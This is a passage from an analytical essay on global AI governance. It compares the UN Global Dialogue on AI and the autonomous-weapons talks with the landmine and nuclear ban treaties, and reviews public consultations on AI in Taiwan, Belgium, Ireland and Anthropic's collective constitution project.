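According to EJIL: Talk!, real commitments are most likely on universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. The speakers agreed on this subject more than any other. They offered much less on where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. In Geneva, however, António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, according to a United Nations transcript, and Costa Rica proposed working out shared terms before the next session.

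Civil society groups thanked the co-chairs for involving them but thought the discussion had left gaps, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. They wanted the summary to include red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit. The red lines listed in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* are mass surveillance with biometric data, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear threats worse. The four areas of convergence include none of these prohibitions, which is unsurprising because some of the governments taking part use AI for surveillance or are developing autonomous weapons.

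The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will chair the next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, will therefore help decide what the world appears to have agreed on. It would be very unlikely to get this kind of agenda-setting power in a negotiation among AI developers.

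### Autonomous weapons

The Dialogue is too new to show whether talks lead to rules. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, have a much longer record. They began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

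Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons, but their large majorities have made little difference to the states that object. At the General Assembly, 161 states supported a resolution on these weapons in 2024 and 156 supported another in 2025, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Russia and the United States were among the five that voted against the 2025 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

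At a review conference in 2021, Russia, the United States and others prevented negotiations on a treaty. The work returned to a group of government experts, and procedure took up much of the following years. The convention's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. But on 4 September 2026 the experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument, without saying whether it would be binding, according to a United Nations transcript.

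The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Many more countries, 163, had voted for the resolution a month earlier, partly because a government can support negotiating an "instrument" and still want it to be voluntary.

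The dispute was mainly over one verb. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on another word. Swiss radio and television rendered it as "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, while WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, gives it as "elaborate". Experts now have two years to produce an instrument and may recommend making it a binding protocol. But they must decide by consensus, so Russia can block that recommendation too.

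Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. The United States pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that same week, but it hesitated to accept a binding treaty. An unwritten promise between two leaders can therefore also give a country a reason not to accept a rule that other countries could invoke.

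Antena 3 reports that China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, so the division was not simply between powerful and weak states. It also counts European and NATO states as open to one, but lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots noted before the conference that some states supporting negotiations had a declared military interest in these weapons.

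More than 60 UN members do not belong to the convention, and the conference shut several of them out of the negotiations. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest. A Sudanese civilian may be in more danger from autonomous drones than a Swiss diplomat is, but neither the convention's membership nor its consensus rule reflects that.

### The landmine and nuclear bans

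After the failure of 2021, campaigners suggested that a group of willing states write a treaty elsewhere and persuade others to join later. Evenimentul Zilei's *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont* reports that their model was the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines.

The landmine campaign had faced the same obstacle. In May 1996 a review conference of the same convention agreed to restrict these mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. At the final negotiations, in Oslo, states could decide by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other states refused, President Clinton declined to sign, and 122 states signed in December.

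Its parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most countries that used to make them have stopped. The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by campaigners, recorded roughly 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,300 in 2013. Clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to the fall. Even the United States, which never joined, hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991.

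The ban has weakened as fear of war has grown. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and recorded casualties that year exceeded 6,000. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 used a similar method with much less effect. The General Assembly voted in 2016 to start negotiations, over the objections of most nuclear-armed states. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties. Some investors now avoid companies that make nuclear weapons, and the treaty obliges its parties to help victims of nuclear testing. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, and several have since expanded their arsenals.

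| | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban | Autonomous weapons talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one state block the text? | no | no | yes |
| Support | 122 signed in 1997 | 122 voted in favour in 2017 | about 100 wanted binding rules in 2026 |
| Major powers outside or opposed | United States, Russia, China, India | all nine nuclear-armed states | United States, Russia |
| Change in weapons | tens of millions of mines destroyed | none by a nuclear-armed state | none yet |

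Each ban had the support of 122 states, so the number of supporters cannot explain the difference. The landmine majority included Britain, France, Italy and other countries that had made or used the weapon, so they could achieve a great deal by changing their own behaviour. The states that voted for the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. Generals could also replace mines more easily than governments thought they could replace a nuclear deterrent.

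Autonomous weapons fall between the two. Many countries make or buy drones, so a majority treaty could affect a large part of the market. But armies in Ukraine now depend on them, and a software update could remove the step in which a soldier confirms the target. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse but would find it much harder to see whether a drone had received that update.

The comparison suggests which rules for civilian AI a majority of countries could usefully make alone. If the United States and China did not join, a ban on training models above a certain capability would resemble the nuclear ban, because most of its members could not train such models anyway. A shared rule on what hospitals and police forces may buy would be more like the landmine treaty, because governments in Africa, Latin America and Europe are customers, and a company that wanted to sell to them would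 have to comply.

### Asking the public

Because governments can claim to speak for people they have never asked, some institutions have consulted members of the public directly, with very different results.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked members of the public what to do about scammers who used faked videos of celebrities in online advertisements. It texted 200,000 phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers who roughly matched the population. They spent a day in small groups online, with experts available to answer questions. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to do this and advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people.

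Decision-makers rarely follow a public exercise so closely. But many Taiwanese were already angry about the scams, and the ministry wanted to act, so a law might have passed anyway. The assembly probably helped by showing politicians that voters would accept strict rules despite concerns about free speech.

Belgium's exercise had less chance of changing anything, because negotiators had already made the most important decision. They settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel began. While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024, its government brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss how Europe should handle AI. They heard from experts and wrote recommendations, and could still comment on how Europe should use AI in future.

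Companies have also asked the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software then sorted people into groups with similar opinions, and the organisers favoured statements that did well in every group. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of two groups that agree with a statement, its score is roughly:

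*p*₁ × *p*₂

Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second support a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). A statement with 65% support in each group scores 0.42 and ranks higher. The method therefore gives a minority more influence than a simple vote would, though it also favours statements too bland for anybody to oppose.

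About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic kept its own constitution but added a principle about respecting disability rights to the version for Claude 3, released in 2024. This changed a product that people around the world use, but Americans had supplied the ideas and the company decided which to keep.

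None of these exercises covered whether a company should build a more powerful model. Ireland has shown that citizens can handle a question this serious when politicians have agreed to respond. An assembly of 99 randomly selected people considered the constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending it. Parliament had promised a formal response before the assembly began, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum. A government could make a similar promise about a law on frontier AI, although the assembly would still represent only one country.

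The UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue reached much further, but its contributors were self-selected, and many were organizations that employ staff to write submissions. A market trader in Lagos, for example, is more likely to answer a text message than to submit a policy paper.

### Delay, vetoes and the appearance of consent

The evidence from disarmament only partly supports advocates of small-group governance, who expect more participants to mean more delay. Axworthy's open invitation produced a treaty with 122 signatories in 14 months, while the 128 members of the weapons convention have spent 12 years discussing autonomous weapons. Canada could move quickly because governments that disliked the ban were free to stay away. The US-China incident channel also shows that two governments can take months to put an announcement into practice.

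Removing the veto can force a choice between a weaker treaty that includes powerful states and a stronger one that leaves them out. If the negotiators in Oslo had accepted the exceptions the United States wanted, it might have joined the landmine treaty, but other states would probably have asked for exceptions of their own. For landmines, the stronger treaty was probably the better choice. For a frontier model, a strict rule that its developer's government rejects may protect nobody, and a weaker rule with a duty to report accidents could do more good.

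Delay also matters more for some technologies, such as weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners say armies have already used drones of this kind in a few conflicts, according to WFTV. With each further year of talks, more armies can buy these weapons and build their plans around them, and they would then have to give up more under a ban. People in the excluded countries may suffer much of the harm from this delay, although their governments are often the ones asking for a faster treaty.

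Another danger is that an institution will present people's participation as evidence that they agree. Sherry Arnstein, an American official who had worked on urban renewal, described this in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which put manipulation at the bottom of the ladder and citizen control at the top. Consultation was halfway up, and she counted it as tokenism when those in charge gave no assurance that they would act on what they heard. By her standard, most public exercises on AI have been tokenistic, including the UN's, however sincere the organisers were.

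The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that one of the co-chairs at the Geneva opening cited the 1,800 organizations present as evidence that the Dialogue was inclusive. A campaigner against mass surveillance presumably counted toward that total. Her attendance made the meeting look more legitimate, even though the co-chairs' areas of convergence did not include her red line. She might have done better to stay away, but then nobody would have raised her red line.

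Meetings that make no decisions can still help lead to one. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The conferences had no power to ban anything, but they helped build the majority that wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Dialogue could similarly build support for a rule on buying AI systems or reporting incidents, if some of its members start drafting one.

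Organisers can make it easier to tell such preparation from participation that is only for show by publishing each proposal with the reason for accepting or rejecting it, and by consulting people before the main terms are settled. The co-chairs of the New York session have until May to decide whether to do this. If they do, a government whose proposal is left out of the summary would at least know who had objected, and could look for allies among those who had not.
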